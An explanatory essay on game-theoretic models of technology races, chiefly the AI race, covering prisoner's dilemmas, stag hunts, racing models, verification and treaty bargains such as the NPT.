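# Why self-interested bargaining may fail to restrain technology races, and what social norms might add

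## Why competitors race toward a danger they share

In a technology race, competitors gain from being ahead, but going faster raises a danger that others share. The competitors may be states, companies or laboratories, and the danger may be an escaped pathogen or a machine that nobody can control. Every competitor may prefer a slower, safer race and know that the others do too, yet they may all still go as fast as they can. Social scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, largely through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose.

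Some of the people running the race for the atomic bomb believed they were racing toward a shared danger. In 1942 the United States and Germany each had a bomb project, and whoever finished first could expect a decisive advantage in the war. Physicists on both sides also worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. According to Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American project, at first thought Nazi rule better than any chance of ending mankind. He later decided that the work would stop only if the estimated chance was above roughly three in a million. The estimate came out slightly lower, so the work continued. Polborn calls that precision a fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model, and suggests that about 1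 percent would have been more realistic.

If the 1 percent risk of igniting the atmosphere was real, neither government could make itself safe by stopping alone, because a German bomb that ignited the air would have killed Americans as surely as an American one. Stopping alone would only have let the other side win the war. Neither government knew how close the other was to a bomb, and in the draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) partly attribute the American choice of speed over safety to uncertainty about German progress.

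This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. "Best" here means prudent, or serving one's own long-run interest without concern for others. A prudent government in 1942 would have cared a good deal about the atmosphere because its own survival depended on it, but it would have given no weight to the harm to everyone else.

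Prudent rivals can still bargain out of self-interest, looking for an agreement that each accepts only because it expects to gain. They may turn the result into a contract, an agreement with stated terms that is backed by a court, an outside body or penalties the parties can impose. A social norm is a rule that people follow, without having to sign anything, because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Physicists follow a norm when they keep a dangerous result out of the journals because their colleagues would think badly of them for publishing it, but they are keeping a contract if they do so because a clause in their grant would cost them the money.

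### The pasture and the small group

The two classic statements of the problem date from the 1960s, and neither concerns technology. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, describes a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herdsmen share it, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 but does 200 worth of damage to the grass. The owner gains 100 and bears only a tenth of the damage, 20, so he profits by adding the cow. If all ten do the same, each gains 100 and loses 200. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone, and wanted coercion to prevent it. (The article was mostly a plea for limits on the freedom to have children, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out; the pasture takes up a short passage.) The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later countered with examples of real commons whose users restrain themselves.

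Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, had already made the general argument that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not contribute to a common interest unless somebody forces them or offers a separate reward for contributing. Each member benefits from the group's success whether or not that member helped, and one member's help makes hardly any difference. Olson was rejecting the earlier assumption that a group will act on its common interest just as a person acts on a personal one.

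Olson made an exception for small groups, which matters here because most technology races have few competitors. His later dictionary article, *Collective Action* (2008), describes two large firms. Each can see that its conduct affects the other's profits, so both have a reason to bargain until they reach the best result for the pair. In a group of a million, nobody notices anyone else's conduct, and the bargaining never starts. By this reasoning, two or three rival laboratories should have a better chance of reaching an agreement. If they fail to restrain themselves, group size can't be the explanation. Olson also counts social pressure among the separate rewards and punishments that hold small groups together, so norms were part of the theory from early on.

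### Four payoffs and three games

Holding back is also riskier in a race than on a shared pasture. A herdsman who holds back loses a little grass to the others, but a competitor who holds back may lose everything to a rival who doesn't. Game theorists model this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other. In a race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

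Each of the two does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing brings 5 and restraint brings 3. If the rival races, racing brings 1 and restraint brings 0. Both therefore race, and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had held back. Joint racing is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no party can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

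One way out is to play the game more than once. When the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of such a game in 1950, the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash commented that a long series is a different game from a single round, and that players who don't know when the series will end can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after one betrayal. With the payoffs above, a player who betrays gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while continued cooperation brings 3 each round. Restraint is therefore at least as good as betrayal if the chance of another round is at least one half. But a technology race may have no further round once someone wins, and it certainly has none after a disaster.

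Small changes to the payoffs produce different games with different remedies.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for racing while the rival holds back | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Payoff to each if both hold back | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Payoff to each if both race | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Payoff for holding back while the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the risk of disaster lowers the expected value of the prize to only 2 for a lone racer. The result is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. (In the fable, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone.) Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, since nobody gains by breaking it, but so is joint racing. With these numbers, holding back is the better bet only if the rival is more likely than not to do the same. More rivals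 make restraint harder to sustain. In a race of five where a single defector spoils the restraint of the rest, each of the other four must be about 84 percent likely to hold back before restraint becomes the better bet. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis used the stag hunt to explain why states that are satisfied with the status quo may still end up worse off than they need be. No higher authority enforces laws among them, and a policy that rewards everyone when all cooperate can be ruinous for a state that cooperates alone.

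Deadlock is a game in which both sides prefer joint racing to joint restraint. Two governments may be in this position if each expects to win or if they think the danger is imaginary. No contract will restrain them, because no bargain would be one that both wanted to keep. What they believe or care about would have to change first.

Payoffs need not come from money and weapons alone. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, observes that a player who feels ethically bound to keep a promise has different payoffs and is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If shame or lost standing takes 3 points from a player who betrays a partner who held back, the payoff for betrayal falls from 5 to 2 and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Fear of the shared disaster had the same effect in the earlier example. This is the simplest reason to think that norms could matter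 in a race, but the penalty has to be large enough. A penalty of 1 point would leave the payoff for betrayal at 4, still above the 3 for mutual restraint, so the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

In these games a player either races or doesn't, but real competitors choose how many corners to cut. The formal debate about technology races starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), which models that choice. The model is about artificial intelligence (AI), though Armstrong and colleagues say it can apply to other races with a large prize for arriving first.

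Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and some number *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

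Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The change also makes its own technology more dangerous by *ε*, but that matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

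The formula shows why more teams raise the danger. An extra rival doesn't reduce the advantage a team gains from a shortcut, but it makes that team's shortcut less likely to be the one that determines whether disaster happens. Each team therefore worries less about its own shortcuts. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose a safety level of *s* = 0.4 and run a 60 percent risk of disaster.

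Knowledge of capabilities makes the danger worse in a different way. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, since caution would lose it the race. When every team's capability is public, safety depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, a runner-up who trails by *Δ* must drop its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. That is worth doing as long as *s* − *Δ* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to the runner-up of letting the leader win. The leader must therefore cut its own safety to *Δ*/*e* to keep the runner-up from trying. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 means safety of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. Two teams that learn they are nearly tied have a reason to drop almost all their precautions.

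The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The pattern has exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and ability matters much more than skimping on safety, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to skimp. Where enmity is low and skimping buys a large advantage, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, though in this model it is safest when they know no one's, including their own. Halving enmity cuts the risk for five such teams from 60 percent to 20 percent. Some enmity comes from real stakes, such as losing a war or a market, and some from distrust. Armstrong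 and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the smallest lead in score wins the whole race and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues relax the first and find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are close to decisive. In a noisier race, rivals who learn that they are far apart ease off, and this outweighs the harm done when others learn that they are close. Polborn drops the second assumption, so the most reckless competitor sets the risk for everybody, whoever wins. The expected harm from cutting corners on safety then no longer shrinks as rivals multiply, but the benefit does, because one small step is less likely to decide a crowded contest. As long as competitors value victory less than they fear the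 disaster, the risk is highest with two of them. This reverses what Armstrong and colleagues found in most of their cases, because the winner is no longer the only one who can cause the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and adjust their speed as they go, and mutual restraint can be an equilibrium when the danger is high enough.

People who accept this mathematics still disagree about what would slow a real race. Some hold that shared danger gives rivals a selfish reason for restraint, so prudent ones will slow down on their own once they see the risk. Others think rivals also need enforceable agreements, but nothing more. A more pessimistic camp expects bargaining between rivals to fail and looks to social norms for the restraint that contracts can't provide. Their critics reply that rivals will abandon norms for power and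 profit whenever the prize is large enough.

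## The case that shared danger makes restraint pay

The most hopeful of these views holds that rivals will restrain themselves, without kindness or courts, if they can see that the disaster would ruin them too. Much of the recent argument for it concerns AI, where people often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that some participants at an October 2026 safety workshop used that description and others rejected it.

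*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses three small games to show how the arms-race description can be wrong. In an ordinary arms race, a side gives up 1 to build weapons and, if it builds alone, takes everything the other has, worth 10. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. In what Grace calls a suicide race, building destroys everything both sides own, so nobody who understands the game builds, whether or not they have a rival. In the third game, building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything. A side that builds alone loses 1 on average, because it gives up 1 to build and is then equally likely to gain or lose 10. If the other side builds, a side loses 6 on average by building too and 10 by abstaining. Each side does best by doing what the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt.

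### How much danger is enough

A philosophy teacher worked out where the prisoner's dilemma ends in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose winning is worth *W*, losing to the rival costs the same amount, and a disaster costs each side *D*. The winner's technology causes a disaster with probability *p*, and joint restraint leaves everyone at 0. A side that races while its rival pauses is sure to finish first, so it expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. That is better than 0 only if

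*p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The crossover comes at 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. It reaches 50 percent only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

Against a rival who races, however, racing is the better choice at any risk short of certainty. Two racers each finish first half the time, so their gains and losses cancel and each expects −*pD*. A side that pauses while its rival races faces the same danger and also loses the race if the technology works, so it expects −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover and a stag hunt above it. In the stag hunt, both sides can hold back without anyone to police them, provided each expects the other to do so.

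How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the crossover, because nobody loses to a rival who has paused. It does affect how much trust the two sides need. Just past the crossover, joint restraint is an equilibrium, but it requires so much trust that hardly anyone would try it. With *D* at nine times *W* and a 12 percent risk of disaster, holding back is the better choice only for a side that is about 81 percent sure its rival will do the same. At a 20 percent risk, 44 percent is enough, but that rises to 62 percent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good.

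Most of the argument depends on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which nobody has measured. The post's author thinks nine to one is conservative, since the disaster could be extinction. A commenter replied that a leader who expects AI to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. For that leader, the loss from a disaster might be smaller than the gain from winning, which would put the crossover above 50 percent.

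Restraint usually leaves some danger too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) gives an example in which two countries could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the AI race, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) One country believes that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction and otherwise a world on its own terms. If its competitor builds it first, the country puts the chance of extinction at 60 percent, and otherwise expects a world on the competitor's terms. If neither rushes, it puts the chance at 10 percent, and otherwise expects a world somewhere between the two.

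Against a competitor who rushes, the country does better to rush as well, since finishing first both lowers the risk and improves the world that follows. Against a patient competitor, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Whether the country accepts that depends on how much it dislikes its rival. Count extinction as 0, a world on its own terms as 1, and the in-between world as the midpoint between its own terms and its rival's. Restraint then pays as long as a world on the rival's terms is worth more than about 0.11. Only a government that thinks defeat is almost as bad as extinction would still rush. (Compton's first view, that Nazi rule was better than any chance of ending mankind, is at the other extreme.)

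Self-interest favors restraint more strongly if every racer adds a danger of its own. In the LessWrong post, only the winner's technology matters, because the author assumes that the first superintelligence would defeat or prevent any later one. By contrast, if two laboratories handle the same deadly virus, it can escape from either. Suppose each racer's project fails independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins both sides. With the same payoffs as before, once *p* exceeds *W*/*D*, or 11 percent when *D* is nine times *W*, holding back is the best choice even against a racer, so it doesn't require trust. Carlsmith makes the same point without the algebra, and Conitzer also concludes that the type of game depends on whether the two parties' risks add together.

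Caution may also be the better strategy against a rival that races, if safety research spills over to the rival. In one of Grace's models, the rival puts all its effort into speed, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. A side that works only on safety gives up any chance of finishing first, but it should still do so, because getting the rival halfway to safety is worth more than an even chance of an unsafe victory. Grace calls these models flawed and says their results are sensitive to the numbers, so they are better evidence against assuming that racing is the best strategy than for any particular policy.

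### Two states and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition in 2025.

Their model has four variables. The capability gap *Δ* is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage *w* runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is the cost of losing control of the technology, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence; in their formulas it makes the result of the race less predictable. A winning state has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if it raced and no chance if it paused. Since a state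 that pauses can still win, pausing in this model is closer to developing the technology patiently than to giving it up.

The 15 percent comes from surveys of experts. Median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5 percent, but among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of catastrophic outcomes more broadly at 10 percent or higher. The surveys give the number some support. But the experts estimated how likely bad outcomes are, and the model requires the amount that racing adds to that likelihood.

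Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/*σ* stand for the boost from racing. Pausing is the best reply to a rival who pauses if

*C* ≥ (*w*/0.15)(1 − *P*)(1 − exp(−*B*)) − 1,

and it is the best reply to a rival who races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*w*/0.15)(1 − *P*)(exp(*B*) − 1) − 1.

Depending on which of these conditions each state meets, the result is one of four outcomes. In "preemption" the only equilibrium is for both to race. In "trust" joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In "harmony" both pause. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The formulas give these results when the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1:

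| Cost of disaster (a safe win is worth 1) | Two equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Harmony |
| 10 | Harmony | Harmony |

Between equal states, a joint pause becomes possible once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and it becomes the only equilibrium when that ratio reaches about 8.9. A head start of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing, so the leader can pause and stay ahead even if the laggard races. The laggard joins the pause once the ratio reaches about 3.6, because its small chance of overtaking is then no longer worth the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also found close races dangerous, but they assumed that a disaster is never worse than total defeat by an enemy. Trust and subversion appear when Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption and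 let each state choose only between racing and pausing.

Doubling *σ* lowers the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint then does less to secure victory. If instead the winner's advantage is cut from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government could therefore make restraint more attractive to its rival by promising to share the benefits of winning, if the rival believed the promise.

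### A pace that neither firm wants to break

Real competitors can change speed repeatedly, as the two firms do in the model that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face the same hazard *λ*, the rate at which a disaster would arrive and end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

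Two firms that are level at the threshold can either race at full speed or pace, which means going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In this model, firms pace by advancing together at speed *g*. They care only about profit and ignore harm to anyone else, so the model is a good test of what prudence can do alone.

Take a constant hazard above the threshold. Racing together makes profits grow faster than pacing together by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), at the price of the hazard *λ*. Joint pacing therefore pays both firms more than joint racing if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). That comparison alone doesn't settle what the firms will do, because neither can choose for both. Fudenberg and Koh find the equilibria by asking what each firm could gain by changing its own plan, and they get three regions:

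- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing can't last. A firm that breaks away and races gets at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever its rival does, and here that payoff is more than pacing brings.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing to the safe pace for a while, even if its rival kept racing.

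The lower cut-off is also the point at which the firms start to do better by pacing together than by racing each other. The two cut-offs differ because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without slowing its rival's.

Suppose, for example, that a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. The cut-offs are then hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year.

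| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value if both pace, in years of present profit | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.0 | 4.4 | Racing only |
| 7.5% | 4.0 | 3.6 | Racing and pacing |
| 12.5% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Pacing only |

At 7.5 percent, racing reduces each firm's value by about a tenth, yet a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Faster safety research makes pacing less of a sacrifice. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the cut-offs would fall to 1 and 2 percent. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up too much, and the leader keeps racing even where it would have been willing to pace from the start.

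### Progress that a rival cannot see

In the model so far, each firm knows how fast the other is moving. But AI companies often use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During this delay, the rival can't see the capability, and it brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds.

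Between the two cut-offs, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a hazard of 7.5 percent, as in the example above, the longest tolerable delay is about 2.7 years. At 6 percent, it is under eleven months. Below the lower cut-off, no delay is short enough. Above the upper one, pacing can survive any delay, although joint racing is now an equilibrium too. Firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator, so verification (the means by which each party checks on the others) matters here.

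In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and both know that both are rational, they stop at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

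Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop can also prevent restraint. Suppose two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, but each firm thinks the other might be the kind that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at moderate trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. This can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, although even faster detection restores it.

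### Retaliation needs a next round

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, prudent rivals may cooperate if each threatens to punish betrayal. With the basic payoffs (3 each for joint restraint, 1 each for joint racing and 5 for racing alone), the threat is enough to sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.5, meaning that each player values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff in this one.

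That assumes the victim of a betrayal can retaliate. If one betrayal wins the race, the loser has no means of retaliating, so the winner keeps collecting 5 in every round, which beats 3 in every round however patient the players are.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, covers the cases in between. In its model, two countries invest round after round in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each round has a fixed chance that one of them succeeds and the game ends. Otherwise both collect returns from their partial progress and play again.

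Suppose those returns are the basic payoffs. A country that accelerates alone raises its expected share of the final prize by 20, and an accelerated finish lowers each country's payoff by 2 because of the shared risk. By Abraham and colleagues' formula, the threat to accelerate forever after a betrayal then sustains restraint only if the chance of AGI in each round is below 25 percent. They keep that chance constant, but note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, the threat of retaliation is weakest near the finish, when the danger is probably greatest. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both countries know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore neither has a reason to cooperate in any earlier one.

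### When only one side sees the danger

In all these models, a danger restrains competitors only if they believe in it, and it can stop a race even if it is imaginary. Roussel and colleagues make this point and argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which has more than 30,000 signatures, polls of the American public, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This is good evidence of concern, but a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and restraint in the model requires a government that would give up a lead. Roussel and colleagues say that competition still dominates, and in *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), a plain-language account of the paper, their research group at KU Leuven treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question.

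Seeing the danger may still not be enough to produce restraint when there are several equilibria. Carlsmith warns that a country which assumes its opponent will defect may cause the defection it expects, and doesn't claim that the real payoffs favor slowing down without enforcement. The fact that competitors are racing is poor evidence about the payoffs. Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race hard even when going fast isn't clearly in their own interest. Some company heads have said they would pause if everyone else did, but this doesn't establish which game they are in, because they would prefer joint restraint to joint racing in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in a stag hunt.

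The problem is worst when a competitor assumes its rival will race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, holding fire keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a side must expect to gain before it strikes first. In the paper's model of the AI race, holding back does not reduce the danger, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to go ahead. The same is true of the crossover payoffs. Against a racer, a side expects to lose *pD* whether it races or pauses, so its choice depends only on the prize.

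A rival who doesn't believe in the danger can therefore lead one who does to race. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one side puts the risk at 20 percent while the other puts it at 1 percent. The doubter's estimate is below the 10 percent crossover, so it races whatever the other side does. The believer would pause if its rival shared its estimate, but if only the winner's technology matters, its best response to the doubter is to race too. Carlsmith adds that a competitor who thinks the danger is unreal may not want an agreement for everyone to slow down. It would then be like a player in deadlock, who prefers the race.

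## The case that enforceable agreements are enough

Some people doubt that prudence alone will stop a race but think a well-made agreement can. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, racing against a restrained rival yields a payoff of 5, and joint restraint yields 3. A fine of more than 2 on anyone who races makes holding back the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the enforcers catch only half of those who race, the fine has to be more than 4.

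Within one country, the state can collect such a fine. Carlsmith is therefore comparatively optimistic about slowing rival AI companies by law, since governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private parties don't solve themselves. Under the rule Carlsmith favors, a company could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. Its safety case would have to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which is far more than AI companies have to produce now. A company that slows down under this law doesn't lose ground to its domestic rivals, because they have to slow down too.

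Domestic law doesn't bind a competitor abroad, and no world government exists to do so. Carlsmith doubts that one would be desirable, given how much power it would concentrate. States that want an enforceable deal therefore have to build the enforcement into the deal.

### Verification and the problem of trust

Verification changes what each side believes about the other without changing the payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this could be enough to prevent a race to superintelligence. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

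On those assumptions, racing is very dangerous for the racer. Rivals have reason to attack its project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

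In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, China has a 20 percent chance of building one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about survival will build a superintelligence under these conditions. But if imperfect inspections lowered the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5 percent, the same government would do better to hold back.

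The more tempting it is to race alone, the better inspections must be. Katzke and Futerman give each side 10 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. A lone racer gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two numbers, which does not fit the game they describe.) A state then does better by holding back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will too. If racing alone gave 9, it would have to be more than 50 percent sure. Above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone would not be enough. The numbers are illustrative, so the optimism depends on the argument that even a lone racer runs terrible risks.

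Arms control treaties are rare, which is odd if verification works this well. Katzke and Futerman adopt the explanation of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a state needs for its security. This is less of a problem when inspectors can easily tell the weapon from civilian technology, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centers that rivals could see from outside the country. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supplement this monitoring.

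They concede that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Those changes would also make it harder to enforce a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted for countries that don't trust each other. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research.

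### Penalties and thresholds

Where a party would still gain by racing alone, an agreement needs penalties. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and demand enough action from them to make a difference, all at the same time. Almost every country joined the United Nations' framework convention on climate change, and every member complied, but the convention didn't require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required cuts from some countries, but the United States stayed out. Canada joined, but its emissions were about 30 percent above its target in 2005, and it then gave up on the target.

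Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. WTO rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate, so it drew up tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin in December 2003. The threat was credible because the EU had its own reasons to carry it out, and leaving the WTO would have cost the United States far more than the steel tariffs were worth. But Barrett suggests the United States probably broke the rules in the first place because retaliation would take so long.

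Another device removes the risk of holding back alone: a treaty that binds nobody until enough parties have joined. In the stag hunt from the opening section, a country that signs such a treaty gets 3 if its rival signs too. If the rival doesn't sign, the race continues and each side gets 1, as it would have anyway. This solves the problem of trust between two parties as long as each can see that the other has stopped. In a larger group, each country may hope that the others will reach the threshold without it. Kyoto had such a threshold, and Barrett finds that it did little to change behavior. Promises that depended on what others did also had a poor record. Before Kyoto, the Europeans offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if other rich countries did the same, but the others refused and Europe settled for 8 percent.

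### Technology in return for restraint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best-known attempt to reward restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states might increase vastly within a decade. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop the spread of weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states, including some that were close to being able to build a bomb, objected to being permanently divided from the nuclear powers and wanted something in return. The final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, commits members to share civilian nuclear technology. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

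Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, that the bargain was essential to getting the NPT accepted, but they also report contrary evidence. When the United States ratified the treaty, it wasn't committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and it was willing to help some that never joined. Some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these studies also finds that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons program.

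Stafford and Trager ask whether rivals in a future race could strike a similar bargain. In their model, two states do research that leads step by step toward a breakthrough in AI, and one is ahead. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, but research sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

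The leader could offer money instead, but then the laggard would fall further behind each year. At some point it would be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing again before that point. The leader, foreseeing that, will stop paying even earlier, and so on back to the beginning, so the two never make the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat. (Money does work in some versions of the model, including some where shared technology doesn't.)

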